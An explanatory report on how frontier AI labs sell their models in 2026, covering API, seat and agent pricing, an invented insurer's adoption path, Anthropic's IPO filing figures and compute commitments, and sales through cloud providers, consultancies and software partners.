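# How frontier AI companies sell their models, how fast customers adopt them, and what that means for the timing of policy

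## What frontier labs sell and to whom

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main sellers in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is gaining on them, and several Chinese labs compete on price. All of these companies serve consumers, but much of their revenue comes from businesses and governments, which buy more slowly and formally.

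The trade calls that side of the work "go-to-market", which means deciding who the customer is, who does the selling, what the customer pays, and who makes the product work afterwards. The customer may be a two-person firm with a credit card or an insurer with 150,000 staff. Customers may buy through a web page or from the lab's own sales team, a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, or a consultancy. They pay per employee, per unit of use, or both. The people who make the product work may be the customer's own programmers, an outside supplier, or forward-deployed engineers, whom the lab employs and places with the customer. Their job is substantial, and the research firm Forrester, in *Introducing Frontier AI Model Platforms*, argues that models "stall in pilots" unless someone connects them to a company's applications, builds them into its workflows and sets rules for their use.

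Which lab leads depends on the measure. Anthropic takes 55% of what enterprises spend on direct access to models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, according to Menlo Ventures in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, so its ranking deserves some caution. A company can spend heavily on one lab's models while building on another's platform, and the order changes when enterprises are ranked by whose tools they mainly use to build agents. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports that of 162 enterprises that named one company, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic.

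The Chinese labs mostly compete with open models, which anyone may download and run. Open models handle 19% of the tokens that US enterprises use but bring in 4% of model spending, because they are cheap. Chinese developers, led by Moonshot with its Kimi models, collect 89% of the spending on open models, according to 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*.

### Three products

The most basic product is access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send text to the model and receive text back. The lab meters both the input and the output. It doesn't supply a user interface, so the customer has to build the application, such as a retailer's customer service bot.

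Labs meter usage in tokens, the small units of text or data that a model reads and writes. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Output can include reasoning tokens, which the model generates while working toward an answer and which do not appear in the answer itself. Labs charge more for output than for input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the company's strongest generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Its price list for developers includes another model, Opus 5.5, at half those rates.

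A seat is one employee's licence to use a finished product, usually sold by the month. OpenAI describes it as paid capacity that a workspace's owner can assign to a member, so the company buys a place rather than a particular person's account. A standard seat in ChatGPT Business costs $20 a month on an annual plan and $25 on a monthly one, and a premium seat with more usage costs $100 and $125 respectively. *Updates to Claude Team* lists the same prices for Anthropic's Team plan. The employee gets the assistant and connections to programs such as Slack and Microsoft 365, and the employer gets a company login, central billing and spending controls. OpenAI also promises not to train its models on the firm's data by default.

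Agents, the newest of the three, are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools, so they use far more tokens than a chat reply. Where a chat assistant would suggest a fix for a software bug, a coding agent opens the files, writes the fix, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Anthropic's coding agent is Claude Code, and OpenAI's is Codex. For office work, Anthropic sells Claude Cowork, which reads files and operates other applications. Coding came first partly because it suits agents. Menlo points out that they do best where they have an environment to act in and results they can verify, and software provides both.

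In practice the products overlap. In September 2026, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat application (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*), so that a user can go from a question to a long task in one conversation. Labs increasingly sell seats that include access to agents and charge extra for the tokens those agents use.

### One purchase from start to finish

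Consider an invented insurer of middling size. Real insurers have gone through each stage it passes through, though rarely in so neat an order.

Employees often start using chatbots at work without their company's approval. Claims handlers, for example, paste letters and accident reports into personal accounts that are free or that they pay for themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that a 2025 MIT project found workers using personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks at more than 90% of companies, while only 40% of companies had bought subscriptions. In its 2026 report, the security company Netskope still put the share of workplace users on personal accounts at 47%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Personal LLM Accounts Drive Shadow AI Data Leak Risks*. When Microsoft, which sells AI tools to employers, asked British employees why they used their own, 41% said they used the same tools at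 home and 28% said their employer offered no approved one.

Letting company content leave its control is awkward for an insurer, since a claim file may contain medical records. The German insurer Allianz was among the firms that reacted early. After ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, it decided to build an internal chatbot so that staff could experiment while the company kept control of its content.

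Our insurer instead lets the head of claims buy 30 standard seats at $25 each per month. The monthly total of $750 is small enough to put on a company card. The purchase needs only a manager's budget approval and a quick check of the login and data terms by IT security.

Companies soon need more than they can buy with a card. According to a buyer's guide from Coworker, a software vendor, OpenAI's Business plan is for teams of 2 to 200 and takes only cards, so a firm that pays by purchase order has to go through the sales department. So does a firm that needs its data stored in a particular region or finer control over what each employee can see. An insurer is likely to need all three.

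In the next, slower stage, security staff examine logins, access rights and data handling. Lawyers read the terms on storage, confidentiality and liability, and procurement negotiates the price and contract length. The resulting contract is less like a subscription than the team plan was. Under Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, the customer pays an annual fee for each seat, and the fee includes no usage. Anthropic charges for every token separately at API rates and, for customers who bought through its sales staff, sends a monthly invoice afterwards. OpenAI also offers token-based Enterprise agreements, alongside others that use prepaid credits. These contracts can be large. Sellers (2026) wrote in *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with* that the broker HUB International gave Claude to its entire workforce of more than 20,000.

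Next the insurer connects the API to its claims system. The American insurer Travelers has done something close to this with a voice assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. The assistant talks to customers after a car accident, answers questions about the policy, gathers the details and submits the claim. Travelers started in eight states and went countrywide within two months, and 85–90% of customers who use the assistant now complete their filing with it. These figures come from a customer story that OpenAI (2026) wrote to sell the product, and they don't include the time Travelers spent preparing for the launch.

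At this stage the bill depends on the volume of claims, not the number of employees. Suppose a claim file runs to 15,000 words, or about 20,000 tokens, and the model writes a 750-word summary, or about 1,000 tokens. With Opus 5.5, reading the file costs eight cents and writing the summary costs two. Travelers handled more than 1.5 million claims in a year. Summarising that many at ten cents each would cost about $150,000, a tiny fraction of the $23 billion the company paid out. Money is therefore not the main obstacle to approval. Because the system now affects customers, the head of claims and the compliance staff have to accept it, and the IT department has to give an outside model access to systems it has guarded for decades. Some insurers avoid part of that work by buying through a supplier such as DXC, an IT services company that builds Claude into the claims platforms it runs for insurers.

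The last type of product is agents, such as those Allianz and Anthropic are developing to take a motor or health claim from the first documents through to processing. Allianz employees take over in sensitive or very complex cases. To satisfy regulators, the two companies are also building systems that log every decision with its rationale and data sources. An insurer's lawyers will probably want both human takeover and logging before they approve similar agents.

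Agents can raise the bill sharply. If an agent takes 40 steps over the same claim file, reads the whole file at each step and writes 250 tokens each time, it uses 810,000 tokens, compared with 21,000 for the summary. At Opus 5.5's full rates, the claim would cost $3.40 instead of $0.10. The real figure would be lower, because labs discount text that a model has recently read (on Fable 5.2, re-read tokens cost $0.20 per million and new ones cost $8). No one approves each step, so control over spending passes from procurement, which negotiates once a year, to whoever manages the account. On Anthropic's plan, that person can cap spending for the whole organisation or for one user. Work stops at the cap until someone raises it or the next billing period begins.

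Labs set prices with this progression in mind. When OpenAI introduced Codex seats with no fixed fee, it said in *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026) that small groups could start pilots, prove the value in a few workflows "and easily expand from there". It closed the offer to new Business customers less than three months later, but the rest of its price list still encourages customers to start small.

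A customer at the last stage does not necessarily rely on one lab. According to its *AI at Work* page, Allianz was using its own chatbot, Microsoft Copilot and Claude in March 2026.

### Counting customers and counting tokens

Someone measuring the spread of AI could record whether this insurer uses it or how much. The adoption rate is the share of firms, workers or people who use the technology at all. The intensity of use is how much adopters use it, measured in tokens, messages, hours or money. Diffusion, the spread of a technology across an economy, includes both.

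In a count of paying firms, the insurer becomes an adopter on the day it buys its first 30 seats. Any later increase in its use leaves the adoption rate unchanged. If each of the 30 handlers has 20 exchanges a day with the assistant, at 2,000 tokens each, they use 1.2 million tokens a day. If agents later process 500 claims a day in the way described above, they use 405 million tokens a day, more than 300 times as many.

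The adoption rate can also rise while the token count barely changes, if thousands of firms buy a few seats each and hardly use them. Light use is common. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that among American businesses that use the payments company Ramp, the median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the median among the top 1% of firms is $10,200.

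Falling prices widen the gap between measures of business AI use. In October 2026, the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI rose by one percentage point, to 56.8%, and their AI spending rose 1.65%. The average price of a million tokens fell 21%. If that average covers roughly the same purchases, the number of tokens grew by more than a quarter in a single month. Business use of AI therefore appears to have grown slowly when measured by paying customers or spending, and quickly when measured by tokens. Ramp's customers are not a cross-section of the economy, and one month proves little about the trend, but the gap follows from how the measures are defined and would appear in other data too.

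Agents are the main reason to expect the gap to widen, because they aren't limited by how many questions a person can type in a day. Menlo found that on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, agent traffic has grown 37-fold since it overtook human traffic in February 2026, while human use has grown fivefold. Developers are heavier users than most, so an ordinary insurer or hospital will be well behind them.

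Economists call a technology that spreads through a whole economy in this way a general-purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) defines it as one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that makes research and development in those industries more productive. Its past examples are the steam engine and the electric motor, with semiconductors and computers as likely modern ones.

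According to the OECD paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (2025), generative AI appears to fit the definition, but the productivity gains may not come at once. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) draws a similar lesson from history, that much of the economic value arrives only after firms have put a capability to use at scale. Our insurer was doing this work between its first seats and its first agents. Governments have to decide when to write rules while different firms are at every one of these stages. To do that, they need to know how fast the technology is spreading and how much time that leaves them.

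## Prices, contracts and the cost of computing

Frontier labs charge by the seat, by the token, or under a contract that commits the customer to a minimum spend. These arrangements differ in who bears the risk when usage changes. With a flat monthly fee per seat, the lab loses money if an employee uses the product heavily enough. Under consumption pricing, the customer pays for the tokens used, so heavy use raises the customer's bill and light use reduces the lab's revenue. A minimum spend shifts the risk of light use back to the customer.

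Anthropic has published the fullest accounts of how this works in practice. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission and disclose its finances and risks. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, ahead of an initial public offering (IPO) in November, and added third-quarter figures in an amendment on 2 November. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the 2026 figures are unaudited.

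### Seats, tokens and minimum spends

Individuals pay Anthropic $20 a month for its Pro plan and $100 or $200 for Max, which has a larger usage allowance, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the filing. Plans have allowances because an agent's tokens can easily cost more than a seat brings in. The insurer's claims agent used $3.40 of tokens per claim at Opus 5.5's full rates, so eight claims would cost more than a $25 seat earns in a month. Customers who reach the limit can pay for a bigger plan or for the extra usage.

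Token rates depend mainly on the model. Sonnet 5.5, which is faster and less capable than Opus 5.5, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the Opus rates. Anthropic also charges less for work that can wait and be processed in batches. Customers who want Anthropic to run their agents pay $0.08 per hour of active session time, plus the token charges. An agent running continuously for 30 days would add about $58 in session fees, so tokens make up most of the bill.

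Large customers negotiate their prices. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has increasingly tried to move them into multi-year deals that they cannot cancel, with a minimum spend in return for cheaper tokens. Suppose our insurer runs 500 claims a day through its agents, at a list price of about $620,000 a year, and a lab offers 15% off for a promise to spend at least $500,000 a year for three years. If usage holds, the insurer pays $527,000 a year and saves $93,000. If usage halves, it uses $264,000 worth of tokens at the discounted price but still owes $500,000. The deal beats the list price only if usage falls less than about 19% below what the insurer expected.

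A fall in list prices would hurt the insurer in the same way, because processing the same claims would then cost less than the minimum. List prices do fall by that much. Sacra lists Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's own page lists the successor, Fable 5.2, at $8 and $40, which is 20% lower. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* accordingly advises buyers to resist long contracts.

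Anthropic and OpenAI both give discounts. Once a customer has used up the tokens it bought, Anthropic strongly resists further discounts while OpenAI is more flexible, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. If agents have become part of the customer's daily work by then, it has little bargaining power unless it can move the work to another lab.

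### Revenue and customers

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.28 billion, with about 80% coming from consumption pricing and the rest from subscriptions. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

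Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. The increase also shrank in dollars, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown to users disliking several of Anthropic's models while being impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

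The October figures fit that forecast. The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year, at about $81 billion at the end of the month, $10 billion more than a month before. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four gives only $68 billion. Run-rate revenue is the more current measure for a company growing this fast, but it assumes that customers will keep using the product as heavily as they just have. Contracts would support much of that assumption for a seller of annual subscriptions, but four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers decide to use its models next month.

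#### Who the customers are

More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to the end of September. More than 1,900 of them passed $1 million, and about 250 passed $10 million. The 11,900 supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, averaging about $230 each, roughly the price of a year's Pro plan.

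*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that only 950 customers had passed $100,000 a year earlier. Many of the 11,900 were probably customers already and passed that mark by using Claude more, so the twelvefold increase doesn't mean that twelve times as many companies use Claude.

The average also includes a few very large accounts. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that the five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each. Their share was about 21% in the third quarter, which implies that it fell from about 29% in the first half. Half the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but its bills came to less than 0.1% of those companies' expenses in the third quarter. Optimists see this as room to grow. It also means that most large American companies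 could stop using Claude with little effect on their budgets.

#### Retention of 900%

Net revenue retention is what a company's customers from a year ago spend now, as a percentage of what they spent then. It leaves out new customers and counts customers who left as spending nothing. At 100%, increases from some customers offset cuts and departures by others. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), written before the filing, had estimated 140% to 170%.

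Part of the gap comes from the low starting point, since many companies were still running pilots in September 2025. Retention can also be high even when many customers leave. Suppose ten customers each spent $1 last year. If eight leave, one raises its spending to $10 and one to $80, retention is 900%, though the seller has lost most of its customers and depends on one of the two that remain. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's customers look like this, but the ratio alone could not rule it out. PitchBook had a related worry and wanted to know what retention would be without Google and Amazon, which are investors, suppliers and customers of Anthropic.

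Retention helps separate adoption from intensity of use. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12.3 times its level a year earlier. If last year's customers now spend nine times as much, they account for about three-quarters of that revenue and newer customers for the rest. The estimate is rough because companies differ in which customers and months they include in the retention ratio. Still, most of Anthropic's growth seems to have come from existing customers using far more, which a count of adopting firms would not show.

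### What it costs to serve a customer

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn. Subtracting that from revenue of $16.28 billion leaves $13.9 billion, a margin of about 85%, which matches the figure in the title of The Information's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The $2.4 billion was 135% more than in the first half of 2025, so the cost then was about $1.0 billion, on revenue of $1.16 billion. The cost of serving customers therefore fell from about 88% of revenue to about 15% in a year.

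The 85% excludes the cost of making the models. Kahn reported that Anthropic spent a further $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Subtracting this leaves $4.2 billion, or 26% of revenue. But the $9.7 billion can't all be computing, because Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for every purpose, including serving customers, was $8.945 billion in the half-year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research budget, including salaries and staff shares. Of the $8.945 billion, at least $6.5 billion went to purposes other than serving customers, more than two and a half times what Anthropic spent on serving them.

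Most arguments about the labs' profitability depend on whether research counts as a running cost. A lab that stopped training new models could keep most of its revenue as profit, though probably not for long, because customers move to whichever model is best for their work. That makes training more like a recurring expense needed to keep revenue than an investment in expansion. But a lab can choose how much to spend on training each year, and that spending doesn't rise automatically when a customer sends more tokens.

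Anthropic publishes a ratio called "compute efficiency", which divides revenue by all spending on compute and infrastructure. That spending includes research computing, which the 85% leaves out, but not salaries or selling costs, so the ratio isn't a profit margin, though it's easily mistaken for one. It rises when customers use capacity that would have stood idle, but also when Anthropic raises prices or trains less.

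| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn |

These figures come from Sacra, Tully and Rijo, but the first quarter's compute and operating loss were obtained by subtraction. The ratio was about 0.68 in the third quarter of 2025, so it rose roughly two and a half times in a year. Anthropic's investor page advertised a compute efficiency gain of more than four times, which must be based on a different starting point or definition.

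Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, three times its revenue, is even easier to misread because about $94 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing. These notes are loans that turn into shares. When the company's valuation rises, the value of what it owes the lenders rises too, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The operating loss for the same nine months, which excludes these changes, was $1.26 billion.

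### Cheaper tasks and cheaper rivals

A customer cares less about the price of a token than about the cost of a finished task, which is the price multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. The two can move in opposite directions. If a better model could process the insurer's claim in 20 steps instead of 40, the cost would fall from $3.40 to $1.70 with no change in the price per token. Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by 40%, according to Rijo's earlier article on that model, which cites the filing. Meanwhile, customers are deploying more agents for more steps and using more tokens per task, according to the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

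A lab that cuts its prices by 20% needs customers to use at least 25% more tokens to keep its revenue from falling, and more than that to cover the cost of the additional computing. So far customers have used more. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so lower prices offset about a tenth of the revenue that growth in usage would otherwise have added.

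AI companies also face pressure from rivals. OpenAI has cut its API prices aggressively, and in one week of August its GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens on OpenRouter, six places above Claude Opus 5. Ranking by tokens favors low-priced models, and OpenRouter cautions that tokens don't translate directly into spending. Sellers may worry more about how customers use the alternatives. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an open model from Moonshot. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with a legal product. Customers that call a model through an API can switch to another with comparatively little work.

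Customers have also begun to object to the total bill. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) described American companies as entering a phase of "sticker shock". It cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive" for them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Forrester found that some organisations had already cut back because of consumption costs. Anthropic's revenue for the following quarter shows that any such cuts were small compared with the growth in use elsewhere.

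### Long commitments, short contracts

Anthropic rents most of its computing power and has committed to buying it years ahead. Its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion in the November amendment, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Reports on the October filing gave lower totals, partly because they counted different things. Kahn's lowest figure, $475 billion, covered cloud computing from major partners, and his highest, $750 billion, added deals to lease chips. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of that amount.

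The terms of Anthropic's computing contracts vary a good deal by supplier. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. The Google and Amazon contracts each include a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay any shortfall. Anthropic can cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. The SpaceX agreement could cost $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. This limits Anthropic's liability but also means that it could lose the capacity at short notice.

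Anthropic's customers have promised it far less. Its remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue for services it has not yet delivered, were $10.8 billion in June 2026 and $13.8 billion in September, less than its revenue in the third quarter alone. These totals consist of advance payments and amounts owed under contracts that customers can't cancel. Many of its other customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice.

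Comparing the $895 billion in commitments with the $10.8 billion in customer contracts, a ratio of about 83 to 1, exaggerates the danger. The commitments run until 2045, and customers without contracts may still keep buying. Rolfes calls Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", and retention of 900% supports the claim that it is repeatable. The payments due soon are a better measure of the risk. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. The first year's payments are five times the September obligations and slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace.

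Anthropic's payments rise after that. It owes about $378 billion between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or $116 billion a year. To keep earning $1.72 for each dollar of compute, as it did in the third quarter, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, two and a half times October's run rate. (This treats the payments as all of that period's compute expense, which is only roughly true, and Anthropic will probably sign more deals.) If run-rate revenue kept rising by $10 billion a month, it would reach that level in about a year. If it stayed at October's level, the payments would exceed Anthropic's revenue.

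### Whether the mismatch rewards fast selling

Anthropic pays the same for the chips it has committed to whether or not customers use them. Once that capacity is available, almost any sale, even at a discount, is better than leaving it idle. Anthropic also has reason to sign customers to minimum spends before a rival does, and to start selling a new model soon after it is ready. To generate the cash for its commitments, Anthropic wrote in the filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Its payments over the next year average $191 million a day. If it held back a new model, existing models would go on selling, but any capacity that only the new model could have filled would be wasted.

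The same incentive applies to customers Anthropic might prefer not to have. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policies or terms of service. Some outside experts believe many of them were querying Claude on a huge scale to train their own models. When Anthropic removes such customers, it loses revenue but still owes for the computing they used.

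Anthropic has enough money, however, to delay a product by a few months or turn away a bad customer. At the end of September it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and could borrow another $14.8 billion. Together these would cover about twice the next year's commitments, even if customers paid nothing. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised since its founding. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

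Profits offer less protection. Anthropic made an operating profit in only one of seven quarters, earning $974 million in the second quarter before losing $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations and $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments. Without the charitable charges, it would have made a third-quarter profit of about $1.4 billion.

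Anthropic pays significantly more for short-term compute than for comparable capacity under its multi-year deals, so it had reason to buy short-term compute only if it was running short. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute spending by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue, though some of the extra computing went to research. A lab that is short of compute has little to gain from using it for discounted work, which may also explain why Anthropic is strict about discounts. So in late 2026 its compute commitments were not yet forcing it to rush sales. That pressure will grow from 2027 onwards, as the capacity arrives and the payments increase, and will be greatest if demand slows at the same time. Anthropic told investors that it expects its growth rate to decline.

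The share sale in November eased Anthropic's cash problem but added a different pressure. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had indicated, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most in any IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD were among the technology companies that agreed to invest a combined $26 billion, so some of the money came from companies that Anthropic pays for computing. The shares closed on their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

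The offer price valued Anthropic at about 42 times its revenue over the previous twelve months. That price makes sense only if investors expect revenue to multiply, and their expectation gives Anthropic a reason to grow quickly even without its computing commitments. Investors can't easily force it to grow faster, because the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. But investors can sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for the payments due after 2027.

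## Selling through clouds, consultancies and software makers

Cloud providers' marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Labs also sell through resellers, consulting firms and software companies that build a model into their own products. These sellers mostly save a lab time. They already have contracts with the customer and have passed its security checks, so much of the slow work that our insurer's lawyers and procurement staff had to do is finished before the sale begins.

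### Cloud catalogues

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power, and each runs a catalogue of AI models that its cloud customers can call from their own software. Amazon's is called Bedrock. If the insurer keeps its claims system on Amazon's cloud, its programmers can choose Claude from the catalogue, and Amazon adds the cost of the tokens to the insurer's monthly bill. The insurer may already have committed the money, because large cloud customers often promise a minimum spend, as Anthropic does. Suppose the insurer has promised Amazon $10 million this year and is on course to spend $8 million. If model use counts towards the promise, its first $2 million of Claude costs nothing extra.

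Anthropic considers itself the seller when customers buy its models through a cloud provider. It sets the price and answers for the service, while the cloud provider collects the money and keeps a cut. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙) relays figures from Reuters, which obtained a draft of the prospectus. In 2025 Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through Amazon and Google and, by Reuters' estimate, paid them about $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar. At the end of that year, the two were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. So even when Anthropic has its own contract with a customer, it may have to wait for Amazon to pass on the money.

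The model runs on the cloud provider's machines, so the insurer's claim files can stay with a supplier it already trusts with them. Each service's terms determine whether the lab can also read or keep the files, so the insurer's lawyers still have to check those terms.

### Microsoft's licence to sell OpenAI's models

Microsoft's arrangement for selling OpenAI's models is different because it holds a licence to them, which was exclusive until April 2026. Directions on Microsoft (2026) explains that, under terms from late 2025, the exclusivity was to last until the two companies decided that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined point at which AI matches people at most tasks. During that period, a company that ran everything on Amazon's cloud could not simply add OpenAI's leading models to its Amazon bill. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser,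 complained in an April memo that the partnership limited OpenAI's reach among businesses, according to index.vn.

Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on 27 April (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI may now sell all its products on any cloud, though they normally launch first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, but Microsoft's announcement doesn't give the percentage or the cap. These payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, so reaching AGI would not end them.

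Microsoft also stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. When Microsoft sells an OpenAI model under its own licence, it apparently now keeps the whole payment, and the sale may add nothing to OpenAI's revenue however many tokens the customer uses. OpenAI's revenue may therefore understate how much people use its models.

The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reports that Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly. Amazon had the most to gain, because in February it had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and its cloud had become the only third-party cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and supervising agents.

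### Resellers and consulting firms

A reseller carries many suppliers' products, signs the contract with the customer, sends one invoice and earns the difference between what it pays suppliers and what it charges. This route is still new. *How Solution Providers Are ‘Exploring’ OpenAI And Anthropic Partnerships* (Haranas, 2026) reports that SHI International, one of the largest resellers, was only "exploring" partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026. Justin Copie, who runs a smaller firm called Innovative Solutions, thought committing to one lab was short-sighted because some of his customers would run Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud and others would run OpenAI's.

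Consulting firms mainly sell their staff's work. The client can still buy tokens from the lab or a cloud provider, so it may have two contracts. To connect a model to the client's systems, the consultants need access to those systems and often to the client's data. They give the lab an introduction to the client's chief executive and enough staff to work with many large customers at once.

OpenAI signed up four consultancies in February 2026 to help sell and install Frontier. *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Boston Consulting Group and McKinsey advise executives on where to use agents and how to reorganise work around them. Accenture and Capgemini do more of the technical work, such as preparing data and connecting Frontier to a company's existing programs. Each firm is building a dedicated team with OpenAI certification, and OpenAI's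 forward-deployed engineers join these teams on projects. The firms do this even though the labs have their own installation companies. Kahn does not report how the partners divide the money.

Both labs have since opened programmes for a much wider group of partners. Anthropic launched its Claude Partner Network in March with $100 million, and by late August it had issued about 85,000 certifications across some 2,000 companies, or roughly 42 per company. OpenAI followed in July with $150 million and a goal of 300,000 certified consultants by the end of the year. That is $500 per consultant, so the partners presumably pay for most of the training themselves. Certifications measure how many people could install the models, and that number may be much larger than the number of customers who want them to.

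### Partners who are also rivals

When a software company builds a model into its product, the customer signs with the software company, pays it and gives it the data. The software company then sends the necessary text to the lab through the API and pays for the tokens. DXC's Claude-based claims platforms work in much this way. If an insurer pays $30 a month per claims handler for such a feature and each handler uses $8 of tokens, the lab receives $8 and the software company has $22 for its other costs and profit.

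This is probably the fastest route, because nobody at the insurer has to choose a lab. The feature can arrive in an update to a program the company approved long ago. Use through this route is also the hardest to count, because a software company with 10,000 business clients is one customer to the lab. Two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). Anthropic did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell how many other companies use its models through those two accounts.

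Labs now also sell finished products that compete with those of the software companies they supply. Cursor, for example, buys models for its coding tool from the labs that sell Codex and Claude Code. OpenAI once decided to stop supplying Cursor and then changed its mind, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). The risk that a supplier could make that decision again helps explain why Cursor built its own model on Moonshot's open one.

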